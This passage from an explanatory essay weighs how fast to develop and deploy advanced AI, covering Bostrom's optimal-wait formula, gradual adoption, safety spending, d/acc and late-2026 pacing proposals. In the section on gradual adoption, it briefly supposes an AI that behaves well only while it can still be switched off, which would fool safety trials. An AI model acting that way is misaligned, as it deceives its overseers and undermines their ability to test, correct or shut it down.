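That compares launching now with never launching, but people could also wait while researchers make AI safer. Bostrom's formula for the best wait is

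wait = (1/r) × log[p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after AI (1/40 and 1/1,400). It gives these results:

| Yearly fall in risk | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 20% or 50% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9 years | 19% |
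| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1% |

Waiting isn't worthwhile if progress on safety is very slow, and it needn't last long if progress is very fast. Bostrom expects researchers to learn most once they have the finished system to study. He would therefore develop it quickly and then perhaps pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a badly designed pause could push the work into military programmes or less careful countries, or become a permanent ban.

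The formula overstates the harm of short waits. It assumes everyone has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, but the real rate is under 0.8% (170,000 deaths a day), because most people are still far from death. With the real rate, the eight-month wait in the table becomes roughly a decade.

Bostrom also counts only people alive now, and leaves the loss of all future generations to later work. An online commenter on his paper objected that people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. The reply was that concern for children does favour waiting, but that people also love their parents, which favours speed. Bostrom's view has the merit of taking the old and the sick seriously, since they are least able to wait. But few parents would accept a 90% risk of their children's deaths in exchange for a 10% chance of living to 1,400. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle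 Häggström calls the accelerationism of Bostrom's paper abhorrent in present circumstances.

### Finding out first

Suppose a town with ten hospitals could let an AI system prescribe drugs. If it tries the system in one hospital first, a hidden flaw will harm fewer patients, and the town will know more before deciding about the other nine. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) studies this choice for a whole economy that can learn about a technology's dangers over time. It finds that the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, and usually to speed up later.

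Another of Acemoglu and Lensman's conclusions should trouble accelerationists. If the possible damage from a technology is large and grows in proportion to its productivity, then faster productivity growth is a reason to adopt it *more slowly*. A technology that will soon be ten times as powerful could soon do ten times the damage, so learning about the danger early is more valuable. Companies that don't pay for all the damage they cause will move too fast. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that Acemoglu and Lensman tentatively favour a tax on machine learning, along with limits on its use in particular sectors.

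The economist Joshua Gans argues that making companies pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them in advance. That may well be true of an AI that prescribes the wrong drug, but liability can't work for extinction because nobody would be left to sue.

Gradual adoption has a related weakness, because it helps only if small-scale use reveals the danger. An AI system might behave well for as long as people can still switch it off. The town's trial would then go smoothly, and the town would wrongly conclude that the system was safe.

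### Paying to lower the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that companies will develop AI anyway and asks how much it is worth spending to make it safer. If a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual American GDP per person.

The right amount to spend on reducing AI risk depends on how much safety the money buys. In Jones's main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in ten years' time. Half of that risk cannot be removed, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the rest. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which is over $4 trillion a year in the United States. This would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The calculation gives no weight to people not yet born, and counting one future generation raises the best spending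 level to 29.5% of GDP.

Nobody knows the true values, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different ones. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it.

The Covid-19 pandemic makes spending on this scale seem less outlandish. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly by cutting back on economic activity, to fight a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. But AI safety research probably couldn't use trillions of dollars well. Another option is to slow AI development, giving up output to gain time. If a slowdown reduced the risk as effectively as Jones assumes spending would, it could be worth several per cent of GDP.

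### Speeding up the defences

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a different compromise in a November 2023 essay. He called it "d/acc", where the d can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. Buterin agrees with effective accelerationists that technology has done people enormous good, and shares their distrust of concentrated power. But he wants to speed up the technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, such as air filters that slow epidemics and software that programmers can prove to be free of certain flaws.

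Trammell and Aschenbrenner give this idea some support. They think encouraging vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering viruses may well reduce the danger from pandemics more than speeding up or slowing down all research. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) adds that a few years' head start for safer technologies could be quite valuable if transformative AI might arrive soon.

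Markets are unlikely to provide that head start by themselves. An air filter in a restaurant protects every diner and everyone they meet later, but only the owner pays for it, so companies will sell too few. Growth figures don't measure the head start either, since a million dollars of filters adds as much to GDP as a million dollars of equipment for making viruses.

It is often hard to tell which technologies are defensive. A program that finds security holes helps a bank to close them and a thief to get in. There may also be no good defence against a superintelligence that wants to harm us. Buterin takes this possibility seriously, and in January 2025 he suggested building AI chips so that the world could cut its available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency. That would be a large concession for someone who wants computing power to grow as fast as possible.

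### Pacing proposals in late 2026

Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, personally estimates the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026). He considers current models low-risk.

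Hubinger's estimate of a 10% risk is about twice what Jones's model allows for faster growth with γ = 2, but only about a third of what it allows if AI also doubles lifespans. So two people who accept that estimate can still disagree about whether to go ahead.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed laws for the companies that build the most advanced AI. The companies would have to assess risks, allow outside testing and admit evaluators into their laboratories. The government could block risky training. The companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

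Even if the next model would have ended all human deaths immediately, about 15 million people, or 0.19% of the world's population, would die during a 90-day delay. If we count only people alive today, the delay is worthwhile when it lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.2 percentage points, roughly a fiftieth of Hubinger's estimate.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He means that established companies would use regulation to shut out competitors. He could be right even if the rules also made AI safer, since a small company may struggle to afford assessments that Anthropic can pay for.

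Other critics think Anthropic is reckless. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because the company warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, November 2026). Amodei's plan would slow that race but not end it, because a much stronger model could start helping to build its successor after at most three months unless the government stepped in.
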